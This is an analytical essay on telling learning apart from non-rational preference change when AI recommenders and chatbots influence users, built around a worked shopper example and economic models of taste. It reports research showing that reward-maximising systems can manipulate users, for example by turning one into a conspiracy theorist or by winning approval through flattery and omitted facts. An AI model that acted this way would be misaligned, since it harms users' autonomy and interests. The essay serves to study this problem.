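# Telling information-driven belief change from non-rational preference change when an AI system influences people

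## Two questions about a changed mind: what changed, and how

Recommender systems, shopping assistants and chatbots influence what people choose, whether by selecting the films, posts or products they see or by answering questions, giving advice and sometimes arguing. Someone who uses such a system for weeks or months may start to choose differently. Researchers in several fields have tried to work out when such a change is learning and when it comes from repetition, habit or emotional pressure.

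Suppose a shopper, Lena, used to choose headphones A, but chooses headphones B after several weeks with an AI shopping assistant. The assistant may have shown her listening tests that taught her B sounds better. Or it may have shown her the brand so often that she now cares about owning it, however it sounds. The shop's sales log would contain the same entry in both cases.

We can ask two questions about Lena's change of mind. The first is whether the change was in what she believes or in what she cares about. The second is whether it came about through reasons she could assess or through a process that bypassed her judgment. People easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other, because learning usually changes beliefs and repetition seems to change tastes.

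### What changed

A belief is something a person takes to be true, including how good an option is on some attribute such as sound quality. "B sounds better than A" is a belief, and Lena can be wrong about it. A basic preference is how much a person cares about an attribute or outcome for its own sake. Lena may care a lot about sound and very little about the logo. Her preference for B over A is a derived preference, which follows from her basic preferences and her beliefs about the two products. She wants good sound and thinks B sounds better, so she prefers B. If she later learns that the listening tests were wrong, she should stop preferring B while still caring about sound as much as before.

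*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) draws on a similar contrast from philosophy and psychology, between beliefs, which describe how the world is, and preferences, which aim at how it ought to be. It defines a preference very broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that gives rise to liking or disliking. That breadth suits the paper's purpose, but it counts both Lena's liking for B and her concern for sound as preferences, and the difference between those two is what matters in her case.

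Economists have usually assumed that only derived preferences change. In the standard theory, as Dietrich and List (2012) describe it in *Where do preferences come from?*, a person's preferences over fully specified outcomes stay fixed, and only their preferences over actions can change, as they learn more about the actions' likely results. On that theory, Lena must have learned something. Dietrich and List think the theory leaves too much out. They describe someone who, after suffering from gallstones, judges food by whether it is healthy and no longer cares whether it tastes rich. (This is not quite a pure change in motivation, because the patient has presumably also learned something about what rich food does to them.) In their own model, such a person's preferences change when properties of the options start or stop motivating them.

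A defender of the standard theory could reply that every such change is really new information about some finer-grained outcome. Dietrich and List find two difficulties with this reply. First, the person would have needed to assign a probability beforehand to every relevant outcome, including outcomes they were unaware of. Second, a person who only ever changed by taking in information would be consistent over time and would have no need to bind their later self. Yet a man fighting an alcohol addiction may stay out of a bar because he predicts what he will want once he is inside. Basic preferences therefore do seem to change sometimes, though it may be hard to establish that one did in a given case.

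Until someone establishes which of the two changed, the neutral term for what happened to Lena is "preference shift", meaning a change in what she would choose or rate highly.

### How it changed

An information-driven change happens because the person received evidence and responded to what it supports. Lena reads the listening tests, sees that most listeners preferred B, and revises her opinion of B by about as much as the tests warrant. Non-rational influence works by means other than giving reasons. The assistant might show her the same logo forty times, or sound disappointed whenever she looks at A. Calling influence non-rational describes how it works and leaves open whether it is bad.

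Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, makes a closely related distinction between persuasion, which changes minds by offering reasons that people can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) instead defines AI manipulation by its secrecy, as covert steering of a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective that the user cannot see. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), by contrast, argues that people can know they are being manipulated, and how, and still give in. Lena's case favours the latter view. She may know that the manufacturer pays the assistant to show her B and still come to like B more. Secrecy makes an influence harder to resist, but seeing a logo forty times gives her no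 reason to prefer B, even if she knows about the payment.

People also have views about how they should come to want things. Franklin and colleagues call these preference-change preferences. Following the philosopher Colburn, they object to hidden techniques because a person influenced by them cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preference. On this account, learning and deliberate work on one's own character are acceptable, unlike manipulation and induced addiction. A related notion is endorsement, which means that the person approves of a change when they know the relevant facts and what caused it.

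### Four combinations

Each kind of change can come about in either way, which gives four cases.

| | Through reasons the person can assess | Through a process that bypasses those reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **A belief changes** | Lena reads independent listening tests and concludes that B sounds better than A. | A shopper hears so many times that a toothpaste whitens teeth that he takes it to be true, though nobody has shown him any evidence. |
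| **A basic preference changes** | After a long argument with a friend, a woman comes to care about the suffering of farm animals for its own sake. | After a year beside a busy road, a tenant no longer minds noise and stops caring whether a flat is quiet. |

A simple and tempting rule is that belief change is fine and preference change is suspect. It has support from David Hume, whom Dietrich and List quote on this subject. He held that a desire is never itself unreasonable, though the judgment that goes with it can be. If only beliefs can be reasonable or unreasonable, then a change in what somebody cares about for its own sake cannot be a correction, and it is natural to look for a cause other than reason.

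The toothpaste case is the first problem for the rule, because the shopper's belief changed though he had no reason to change it. If a shopping assistant had repeated "B sounds better" to Lena until she accepted it, the assistant would have changed only a belief, so the rule would allow this. The rule would also allow an assistant to lie to her about the tests.

The woman who came to care about farm animals is a different kind of hard case, because she weighed an argument and could have rejected it. A follower of Hume may answer that she must have cared about suffering all along and only learned some facts about farming. That is sometimes the right description. But Immanuel Kant held that people can assess their ends as well as their means. Dietrich and List's model leaves room for this, because it allows a comparison between the properties that motivate a person and those that ought to,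 by whatever standard one adopts. On such a view, she may have changed her basic preferences, and for good reasons.

Even habituation is often welcome. Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that Aristotle wanted moral education to shape desire through habit, and that democratic societies still expect schools to cultivate fairness, tolerance and self-control. Public health bodies try to change what smokers want. Much of this works by practice and example as well as by argument, and few people would want to abolish it. So finding that Lena's change bypassed her reasons does not settle whether anyone wronged her. It does rule out the defence that the assistant merely informed her, and it makes it more important whether she endorses the change.

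### Why the matter arises with AI systems

Advertisers and teachers changed people long before computers did. AI systems differ in that they are adjusted automatically to raise a score based on the reactions of the people they influence. A recommender system may be scored on clicks, and a chatbot on users' approval. Either system can raise its score by serving people better as they are, or by changing them so that they click or approve more readily.

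*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works this out in a formal model of step-by-step decisions in which the person's evaluations may change. In its simplest example, a system can, at each step, expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes such material at first and rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100. For any run longer than two steps, a system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will expose him at every step. This can happen without anyone intending to convert him. The toy example shows that such an incentive can exist, but not how often real systems act on one.

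Shortening the period over which a system counts its score does not reliably help. Clickbait, meaning a misleading headline, raises the score immediately but erodes the user's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may learn to avoid it. In Bob's case, by contrast, looking further ahead makes the problem worse.

Chatbots learn partly from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. Carroll and colleagues liken this, under some simplifying assumptions, to scoring a whole interaction by the person's judgment at the end, after the answers have influenced it. A better answer raises the score, but so may flattery, an authoritative tone, or leaving out an awkward fact.

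We can't tell from the feedback alone which of these was at work. A rating depends on the person's whole cognitive state, meaning everything inside them that affects how they evaluate an outcome, including beliefs, preferences, emotions and fatigue. Current methods combine all of these into one learned measure of what the person wants. Suppose Lena's rating of the assistant's suggestions goes from two stars to four. The extra stars reward good advice if she has learned that B sounds better, but they reward the forty showings if she has grown attached to a logo. Training reinforces the assistant's behaviour equally strongly in both cases. Carroll and colleagues think it odd to count a mere change of belief as a change in what a person wants, and they favour modelling beliefs separately. They add that this already requires a value judgment. For example, one would want to stop a system from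 being rewarded for leaving its user with worse beliefs, perhaps by scoring outcomes as the user would rate them if her beliefs were correct.

Commercial incentives make the problem worse. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes "preference laundering", in which a personalised system gradually shifts its users' wants toward commercially or politically valuable ends and then appears to be serving those wants. Regulators who look only at behaviour may miss this. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), published while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, warned that a system could alter preferences without immediately affecting behaviour, and proposed that the law expressly cover preference manipulation.

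Strict limits on how AI systems may change people would rule out much that people want. Carroll and colleagues test a rule that allows a system only actions that leave a person's evaluations to develop as they would have without the system. In most of their examples, this leaves only doing nothing. A milder rule permits influence as long as every version of the person, before and after, would rate the result at least as highly as inaction, but in Bob's case it too leaves only inaction. Tutoring programs and therapy chatbots exist to change their users, and under the first rule the shopping assistant could not even show Lena the listening tests, because they would alter her opinion of B.

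The pattern of ratings also can't show which changes to allow. Carroll and colleagues observe that the same numbers in Bob's example could fit a different story, in which the influence is desirable. For example, a reluctant student might hate the first hour of mathematics and love every hour after it. Distinguishing the student from Bob requires knowing what changed in each of them and how.

### Who works on it

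Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would want, come to the problem through the scores just described. Kanwal and Tran treat alignment itself as the task of governing how systems influence what people come to want. Economists and decision theorists, later joined by logicians, supply the models of belief and preference. Both logic and rational choice theory traditionally treated preferences as fixed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* entry. Philosophers ask which influences respect a person's autonomy. Franklin and colleagues want these groups to combine with psychologists, marketing scholars and lawyers in a single "Preference Science".

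Persuasion researchers have the most data. Simon reports an experiment, by the UK's AI Security Institute and others, in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models. Their attitudes moved by around 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale, relative to a control group, and models that put more factual claims into their answers persuaded more. This suggests that people were responding to information, but the claims were not necessarily true, and an attitude score does not separate what participants came to believe from what they came to care about. Recording only people's final decisions can miss even more. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that an AI system's answer may strengthen or weaken a belief without changing the person's decision. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025)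 randomly assigned people to chatbots that either sought or avoided a relationship with them, and tracked their preferences over 20 daily sessions. This is closer to Lena's weeks with her assistant than a single conversation about politics is.

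## Beliefs, basic preferences and the preferences derived from them

A star rating mixes what Lena believes about the headphones with what she cares about. A simple model keeps the two apart. Suppose she judges headphones by their sound and by the prestige of the brand. Each attribute has a weight, which is how much she cares about it. Each product has a score from 0 to 10 on each attribute, which is how good she believes it to be. The value of a product to her is the sum, over the attributes, of weight times believed score:

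value = (weight of sound × believed sound) + (weight of prestige × believed prestige)

The weights represent her basic preferences and the scores represent her beliefs. Dietrich and List credit the economist Kelvin Lancaster with introducing into consumer theory, in 1966, the idea that preferences over goods depend on the goods' characteristics. Adding up the attributes is a simplification, since someone who finds a famous logo embarrassing on headphones that sound terrible does not value prestige separately from sound.

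### Two ways to the same lead

At first Lena gives sound a weight of 0.8 and prestige a weight of 0.2. She scores A at 6 for sound and 4 for prestige, and B at 5 for sound and 7 for prestige. A is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6 to her and B 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.4, so she buys A.

Now she reads the listening tests and concludes that B deserves a 7 for sound. B rises to 7.0 while A stays at 5.6. Alternatively, she never sees the tests, but her weights move to 0.4 for sound and 0.6 for prestige. A falls to 4.8 and B rises to 6.2. B leads by 1.4 in both cases.

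| | Weight of sound | Weight of prestige | B's sound score | Value of A | Value of B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 | 5.6 | 5.4 | −0.2 |
| She learns about B's sound | 0.8 | 0.2 | 7 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| Her weights move | 0.4 | 0.6 | 5 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Both happen | 0.4 | 0.6 | 7 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 2.2 |

A score can also be an average over possibilities. If Lena thinks B's sound is as likely to be a 3 as a 7, her score for it is 5, and tests that rule out the 3 raise it to 7.

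Changing a score affects only one product, while changing a weight affects every product that has the attribute. Suppose Lena is also choosing between two speakers, D (7 for sound, 2 for prestige) and E (4 for sound, 8 for prestige). With her original weights she prefers D, by 6.0 to 4.8, and the tests of headphones B give her no reason to change that preference. With the new weights she prefers E, by 6.4 to 4.0, although she has learned nothing about speakers.

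All this assumes that the weights describe something in Lena. Many economists use "preference" as shorthand for behaviour, so that preferring B to A just means never choosing A when B is available. On that view, Lena's two histories contain the same change of preference between A and B, and there is nothing further to ask about that pair. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, instead take preferences to be mental states that cause choices. To distinguish learning from a change of taste, we need something like their view, even though choices are often the only evidence available.

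### When both change at once

After several weeks with a shopping assistant, Lena may well have read the tests and grown fond of the brand. In that case, B leads 7.0 to 4.8. A was ahead by 0.2 at the start, so the lead has moved 2.4 points in B's favour, and it would be useful to know how much of this came from learning.

The share of the shift that comes from information depends on whether the tests or the new weights are counted first. If the tests come first, they move the lead from −0.2 to 1.4, a gain of 1.6 points, and the new weights add the other 0.8, so information accounts for two-thirds of the shift. If the weights come first, they add 1.6 points and the tests add 0.8, so information accounts for one-third. The order matters because the news about B's sound adds two points multiplied by Lena's weight on sound, which comes to 2 × 0.8 before her weights change and 2 × 0.4 afterwards.

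One compromise is to average the two orders, which credits each change with 1.2 points. This is the Shapley value from game theory, and it weights both orders equally. In Lena's case, one order may be more accurate. If she read the tests in the first week and the logo only began to affect her in the third, then the tests account for 1.6 points and the logo for 0.8.

Even the true sequence of changes does not answer every question. The tests alone would have had an effect of 1.6, but without them B's lead would be only 0.8 smaller. Either the tests or the logo would have been enough to lead Lena to the headphones she bought, so removing just one would not have changed her purchase.

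The even split also assumes that the two changes had separate causes. If fondness for the brand made Lena read the tests more generously, the logo caused some of the change attributed to information. The split also depends on how the weights are scaled. Doubling both of her new weights would leave every choice the same but raise B's lead in the third row of the table from 1.4 to 2.8. The figures here keep the weights adding up to 1, which is reasonable but is not a fact about Lena. A range of 0.8 to 1.6 therefore describes her case better than the midpoint does.

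### Stable tastes

Some economists would say that the third row of the table is never needed. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain changes in behaviour by prices and incomes. This requires a broad notion of price. In their theory, people use goods, time and skill to produce the "commodities" they want, such as the enjoyment of music. Each commodity has a hidden price, which is what it costs the person to produce one more unit.

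Someone who listens to a lot of classical music may come to want more of it. On Stigler and Becker's account, this is because listening has made her better at appreciating music, not because her taste has changed, as the usual explanation has it. They call this accumulated ability consumption capital. She cares about enjoying music exactly as much as before, but she listens more because each hour now yields more enjoyment. On the same account, each use of heroin reduces the user's capacity for euphoria, so he needs more heroin to get the same euphoria. If he does not cut back much on euphoria as a result, he will take more heroin while getting less out of it.

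Advertising gets similar treatment, as something that changes how much of a commodity people believe they get from a product. If Lena thinks that a €200 pair of headphones brings her four units of prestige, she is paying €50 a unit. An advertisement that convinces her it brings eight halves the price per unit, and she may buy the headphones without caring any more about prestige. In the model, B's prestige score goes up and her weights stay the same.

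Stigler and Becker argue that this is more than a change of vocabulary because it yields predictions. For instance, a tax should reduce addicts' use of a harmfully addictive good only a little, but should have a relatively large effect on a good like music. They concede that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and defend it by how much it helps economists explain. That is a reasonable way to choose a research programme, but it does not show that a particular shopper's weights stayed the same.

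The theory also wouldn't help a shop show that it had merely informed Lena. Stigler and Becker say the knowledge that advertising produces may be "real or fancied", so a false belief that B brings respect lowers the hidden price just as a true one would. They also doubt that one can tell informative from persuasive advertising by its content, since an accurate offer to sell a genuine dollar bill for ten cents would be highly persuasive. Their theory therefore treats Lena's change as a change in belief, but leaves open whether she had any reason for the belief.

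In an early critique of this approach, the economists Robert Pollak and Michael Wachter argued that some of the things economists called commodities were really measures of how satisfied people were. An economist who describes how goods "produce" such a commodity is describing people's tastes and calling them technology. Pollak and Wachter recommended commodities that one can count, such as the number of a child's dental cavities, over vague ones such as "child quality". Becker did accept one limit. He held that there are far fewer commodities than goods, and cited Jeremy Bentham's list of 15 basic sources of pleasure and pain. A short list makes it harder to invent a new commodity for every puzzling purchase. *Endogenous tastes in demand and welfare analysis* (Pollak, 1978), published in the same journal a year after Stigler and Becker's article, examined the alternative, in which tastes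 depend on things inside the economic theory, such as what a person has consumed before.

If tastes change, it is hard to say whether a person is better off. John Harsanyi wrote about welfare under variable tastes as early as 1953, and Lena's numbers show the difficulty. When she learns about B's sound, her weights stay the same, and by those weights B is better for her by 1.4. When her weights change instead, switching to B leaves her 0.2 worse off by the old weights and 1.4 better off by the new ones. The difference between her original 5.6 with A and her later 6.2 with B doesn't measure a gain of 0.6, because the two figures use different weights.

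Adding up Bob's ratings from before and after he became a conspiracy theorist was a comparison of this kind. Sticking to the first set of weights also has a drawback. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot that always followed its user's initial evaluations would keep encouraging unhealthy thought patterns he approved of at the start, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

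### Theories in which tastes can change

Economists have been slow to study preference change, and Hargreaves Heap still calls it a "blind spot" for the discipline in *What to Do about Preference Change?*. Philosophers and decision theorists have studied it more.

*A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) sets out an earlier version of the theory behind the gallstones example. Dietrich and List call the features that shape a person's preferences "motivationally salient". A wine drinker may know that wines differ in acidity but not care, and then acidity can start to matter to her without her learning anything new.

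They impose two conditions. The first is that a person is indifferent between options that are alike on every salient feature. The second, in its simple form, is that a newly salient feature can change the preference between two options only if they differ on that feature. If at least three features can make a difference, a person meets both conditions exactly when the value of each option is a sum with one term for each salient feature. This generalizes the sum used for Lena. With only two features, as in her case, a sum still satisfies the conditions, but they no longer guarantee one.

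This theory is stricter than the model with weights because a feature is either salient or not. At the start, sound contributes 4.8 to the value of A and 4.0 to the value of B, and prestige contributes 0.8 and 1.4. Lena prefers A if only sound is salient, and still narrowly prefers it if prestige becomes salient too. She switches to B only if sound stops being salient. To represent a fall in the weight on sound from 0.8 to 0.4, one would have to let the contributions themselves change, or divide sound into finer features such as bass and clarity, some of which stop mattering to her.

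Dietrich and List give the example of the many car buyers who used to prefer SUVs for their convenience and later switched to small cars, although everyone had known all along that SUVs burn a lot of fuel. They attribute the switch to energy use becoming salient. Rising petrol prices could also explain it, and Dietrich and List deal with this only by presuming that some change would remain after allowing for the price. The example therefore illustrates their theory better than it supports it. Their theory does allow new information and a change in salience to act at once. When people are uncertain about outcomes, new information alters the probabilities they attach to each outcome, while a change in salience alters how much they value it.

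In a later paper, Dietrich and List drop the requirement that features add up and suppose instead that a person has a fixed ranking of combinations of properties. In their example, someone ranks "sweet and healthy" above "healthy" alone, and that above "sweet" alone. She prefers a healthy cake without sugar to a sweet, unhealthy one when both properties are salient to her, but prefers the sweet one when only sweetness is salient. Her preference between the cakes reverses while her ranking of the combinations stays the same, so even this theory of preference change keeps something in the person fixed.

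In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, the philosopher Richard Bradley (2009) examines Becker's claim that fixed and universal tastes can provide a general framework for explaining behaviour. Each of his three models allows more to change than the one before. In the first, only a person's information changes. In the second, her prior beliefs, the opinions she brings to the information, may change as well. In the third, her fundamental desires may also change. The first model fits Lena if she reads the tests, and the third fits her if her weights change. The second fits the shopper who came to believe a claim about a toothpaste only because he kept hearing it.

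Bradley's earlier paper, *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007), treats a change of preference as a matter of judgement and of making up one's mind, and rejects the view that it results mechanically from intrinsic desires and information. The woman who came to care about farm animals after a long argument seems to fit this description. In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff objects that Bradley's model is unrealistic and neglects an important way preferences change. He compares it with a model in which a person who changes some preferences then revises others to stay consistent. Lena would be doing this if, after switching headphones for prestige, she changed her choice of speakers because it no longer made sense.

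### Is a taste for the brand a belief about respect?

The standard theory explains every apparent change of taste as the result of new information, so someone defending it would deny that Lena's weights moved. Perhaps she has always wanted respect, and the assistant has led her to believe that people respect the owners of B. On this account, she still has the same preferences over "owning B among people who admire it" and "owning B among people who don't notice", but she has changed her mind about how likely each one is.

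Her purchase is easy to fit this way. With the weights fixed at 0.8 and 0.2, raising B's prestige score from 7 to 9 puts B ahead, 5.8 to 5.6. The full lead of 1.4 is harder to fit, because B would have to beat A on prestige by 11 points on a scale that stops at 10. But a theorist who is allowed to add new attributes or stretch the scale can fit that lead too, along with any other numbers.

So the redescription needs justification, which it can get by predicting something beyond the purchase it was brought in to explain. Stigler and Becker, for example, suggest that people get social distinction from fashionable goods. They infer that fashion should concentrate on things that other people see and that wear out fairly soon, so there should be fashions in clothes but not in car pistons.

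If Lena wants respect and believes that B will bring it, she should want B for the train and not care much what she wears at home alone. She should also go back to A if she finds out that her colleagues can't tell the two apart. If both turn out to be true, respect was her basic preference all along, her preference for the brand was derived from it, and a belief changed rather than a taste.

Suppose that she wants B at home too, and still wants it after learning that nobody notices. The theorist might answer that she wants self-respect. If she shows no sign of thinking more of herself, he might say that she believes B will bring her the satisfaction of owning B. Each new answer protects the theory by giving up one of its predictions. The last answer is only her taste for the brand relabeled as a belief, and we know nothing more about why she buys the headphones. Pollak and Wachter made a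 similar complaint about commodities nobody could measure.

People who say that tastes change have to meet the same demand. They can just as easily explain any purchase by saying that some feature became salient to the buyer. Dietrich and List acknowledge this worry about their theory, and reply that it becomes testable once someone says in advance which features can be salient, or which circumstances make them so. For example, if at most three yes-or-no features can matter to a person at a time, she can sort options into no more than eight levels of preference. The claim that Lena's weights changed implies that she will also choose differently among speakers. If she turned out to care about prestige only in the headphones the assistant had shown her, that would count against the claim.

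Some preference changes are hard to redescribe as learning even without such tests. Learning rules possibilities out, so learning alone has difficulty explaining why someone would switch back and forth between the same two preferences. Dietrich and List point out that a learning account can handle such switching only by adding so many options for the person to have beliefs and preferences about that the theory no longer describes a psychologically plausible mind. They are more sympathetic to an account in which a person has fixed preferences over options as she perceives them, and only her perception varies. They think the choice between this description and a change in salience is partly a matter of interpretation, and that we may need psychology to decide.

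The opposite mistake is also possible, because a weight can fall when somebody learns something. Lena might care less about sound than she used to because she has found that she can't hear the difference on a noisy train. In the table this would look like a change of basic preference, but her concern for sound was itself a derived preference. She wanted good sound in order to enjoy music, and she still wants to enjoy music.

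The line between beliefs and basic preferences depends on how we describe the options, since which weights count as basic depends on where we stop asking what Lena wants a thing for. But what she would do if she learned that nobody respects owners of B does not depend on the description. It can change with time, though. She may at first want B because she thinks it impresses her colleagues, then change jobs, work alone, and find that she still prefers it, having come to care about the brand for its own sake.

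A shop accused of changing its customers' tastes has an obvious interest in describing the change as one of belief, because it can then say that its assistant only taught Lena how prestigious B is. To support this claim, the shop would have to show that she would stop preferring B if she learned that the prestige was imaginary, and that the assistant had given her some reason to believe B was prestigious.

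## Why choices alone do not show which of the two changed

A shop's sales records can't support its claim that it merely informed Lena, even if they include everything she bought, because a change in her beliefs and a change in her weights can lead to exactly the same purchases.

People don't choose the same way every time, so economists often model the chance that someone picks an option. A common formula is the logit rule, which makes that chance proportional to the exponential of the option's value. Better options then win more often, but not always. With two options, only the lead of one over the other matters:

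chance of choosing B = 1 / (1 + e^(−lead))

A lead of zero gives B a 50 percent chance of being chosen. At the start B's lead was −0.2, so Lena would have chosen it about 45 percent of the time. After her weeks with the assistant the lead was 1.4, which gives about 80 percent. The lead would be the same whether she had read the listening tests or come to care more about prestige, so someone who watched her make a thousand choices would see her choose B about 800 times in either case.

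The formula treats one point on Lena's scale as one unit of value. A careless shopper would respond less to the same lead and a careful one more, so a change in how carefully someone chooses could also explain some shifts. If Lena had begun by choosing B 60 percent of the time, she could have reached 80 percent with the same beliefs and weights by choosing more consistently. But she began below 50 percent, so greater consistency would have made her choose B less often.

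### A question that fixes the facts

A fixed-facts question asks a person to assume certain facts about each option and then choose. For Lena, the question could use the scores she believed at the start: "Suppose A scores 6 for sound and 4 for prestige, and B scores 5 for sound and 7 for prestige. Which would you choose?"

If Lena has only read the tests, the question asks her to set aside what she learned from them. With her old weights B trails by 0.2 again, and she picks it 45 percent of the time. If her weights have moved, the question takes nothing away, because she never changed her opinion of B's sound. B still leads by 1.4, and she still picks it 80 percent of the time. A second question can stipulate the new scores, with B at 7 for sound. The model predicts these shares for B:

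| | Her actual choices | Told to assume the old scores | Told to assume the new scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 45% | 45% | 80% |
| She learned about B's sound | 80% | 45% | 80% |
| Her weights moved | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Both happened | 90% | 80% | 90% |

If Lena has only learned something, she answers both questions just as she would have at the start. Checking this requires knowing how she would have answered then, either by having asked her at the time or by asking similar shoppers who never used the assistant.

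One answer is only weak evidence of which of the two changed. If Lena's weights have changed, she is less than twice as likely to answer "B" to the question with the old scores as she would be if she had only learned something. Over ten such questions, we would expect about eight "B" answers if her weights have changed and four or five if she has only learned something. The ten questions should describe different pairs of products, since someone asked the same question ten times may just repeat her first answer.

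Fixed-facts questions show what changed, but not how. The shopper who came to believe a toothpaste claim by hearing it repeatedly would drop his preference if told to assume that the toothpaste doesn't whiten teeth. Someone who believed the claim after reading a good trial would give similar answers.

### Why a longer record of choices does not help

If Lena's weights had moved, she would also switch from speakers D to speakers E, so the shop could look for that switch instead of asking the questions. This works only if her beliefs about speakers stayed the same, and an assistant that talked about brands for weeks may well have changed those too.

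Standard decision theory values an option by multiplying the probability of each possible state of the world by what the option would be worth in that state, then adding up the results. The probabilities reflect beliefs and the worth of each outcome reflects preferences, but choices reveal only the products. If the worth of an outcome can depend on the state, many different pairs of beliefs and preferences fit the same choices.

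Suppose that what headphones are worth to Lena depends on whether her colleagues notice them. Here are two versions of her:

| Chance that colleagues notice | A, if they notice | A, if they don't | B, if they notice | B, if they don't | Overall value of A | Overall value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| 25% | 4 | 4 | 16 | 2 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

In the bottom row, Lena thinks it half as likely that anyone will notice, but what happens if someone does matters twice as much to her. The outcomes when nobody notices are more probable and matter correspondingly less. The same adjustment works for any other product the shop could offer, so we cannot tell the two Lenas apart by anything they buy. This is the mathematical form of the earlier puzzle about whether a taste for the brand is really a belief about respect.

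In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that sufficiently consistent choices do determine a person's probabilities, as long as a given outcome is worth the same to her in every state of the world. Under that condition, we can offer Lena a bet that pays €10 if her colleagues notice her headphones, see how much she will pay for it, and work out how likely she thinks they are to notice. But her choices can't confirm the condition, which is an assumption about her preferences. For example, ten euros might mean more to her on a day when everybody ignores her.

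So far Lena has chosen sensibly given what she believes and wants, apart from some randomness. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They study inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring people's goals from what they do. Most of these methods assume that people choose perfectly or by something like the logit rule, so repeated mistakes lead to wrong inferences. For example, if a man keeps breaking his resolution to stop drinking, these methods would infer that he wants the drink more than he wants to keep the resolution.

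Armstrong and Mindermann therefore split a person into goals and a "planner", which is whatever turns goals into actions, including any biases and false beliefs. They assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even so, every possible set of goals fits the behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that produces the same actions whatever the goals are. Lena's purchases would be the same if she had no goals and just bought these things, if her only goal were to do exactly what she does and she achieved it perfectly, or if she wanted the opposite of everything she buys and always failed to get it.

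The proof takes one line. Most of the paper argues against the obvious reply, that these explanations are silly and we should prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given a full description of someone's behaviour, a few extra instructions are enough to build each of the silly explanations, so they are among the simplest that fit. Reversing both the goals and the planner of a sensible explanation also gives one of about the same length, so we can't even use simplicity to distinguish what Lena wants from its opposite.

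A sensible explanation has to contain a lot of detail about how people go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people would have to give the size of each such effect. Armstrong and Mindermann base the claim that a sensible explanation needs this much detail on examples and the failure of past attempts, and they present it as a conjecture. The results about simplicity also depend on the programming language, though only a contrived language would reverse them.

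They conclude that inferring people's goals requires what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that we can't get these from observation alone. People make such assumptions about one another all the time and often agree. In Lena's case, the answer depends on which assumption we make. If we assume that nobody wants a logo for its own sake, her new purchases are a mistake that the assistant caused. If we assume that shoppers know what they like, she has acquired a taste.

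The same difficulty affects a definition of manipulation in the paper's appendix. Under this definition, an AI system manipulates people or overrides their preferences when it pushes them into situations where their behaviour serves their own goals badly. To apply it to the shopping assistant, we would need to know Lena's goals.

Answers to questions are behaviour too, so strictly the proof also covers fixed-facts questions. Such questions still help because we need to assume only that Lena understands the question, accepts the stipulated facts and answers sincerely. These assumptions are modest, and we make them in most conversations, but they can fail.

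### What reward learning picks up

AI developers face this problem when they use feedback to train a model. Reward learning means using ratings or choices to estimate a function that scores outcomes as a person would. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function at a given moment as whatever the best available reward learning technique would produce if a developer applied it to that person then. This function reflects the person's whole cognitive state, so it may imply that a weak chess player is trying to lose, or that someone prefers to eat a doughnut he had said he didn't want.

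They would generally not count changes of belief, fullness after a meal or passing bodily urges as changes in the reward function. But their formal model does not specify what counts, and in practice the distinction depends on what current techniques can separate. They see two ways to find out what a person truly wants, if there is such a thing. Developers could model every bias well enough to correct for it, or they could get feedback from the person under ideal conditions, fully informed and calm. They expect neither to be achievable.

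In their review of related work, Carroll and colleagues say that the literature lacks attempts to separate changes in reward from "updates in belief regarding reward functions". This phrase could refer to the person's beliefs or to an observer's beliefs about what the person wants, but Carroll and colleagues connect it to their discussion of belief change.

Two papers from late 2025 address parts of the problem. *Moral Change or Noise?* considers people whose moral judgments change while an AI system is learning from them, and distinguishes legitimate changes, such as a change in moral reasoning, from changes that developers might want to ignore. Developers can handle legitimate changes by giving more weight to a person's latest choices, and random variation by using training methods that tolerate noisy feedback, but they can't tell from the choices alone which kind of change has occurred.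 *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* measures people's beliefs before and after they see an AI system's answer, but not what they care about. Making the separation that Carroll and colleagues wanted would require measuring both in the same people.

Carroll and colleagues pair Bob, whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist, with Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or do nothing. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100, but the nudge energises her, and she then rates nudges at +100. Once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she will be tired and won't want it.

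The mathematics is the same as in Bob's story, yet most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want the trainer to nudge Diana. A system that might face either of them and decides what to do from the mathematics alone will go wrong with one of them.

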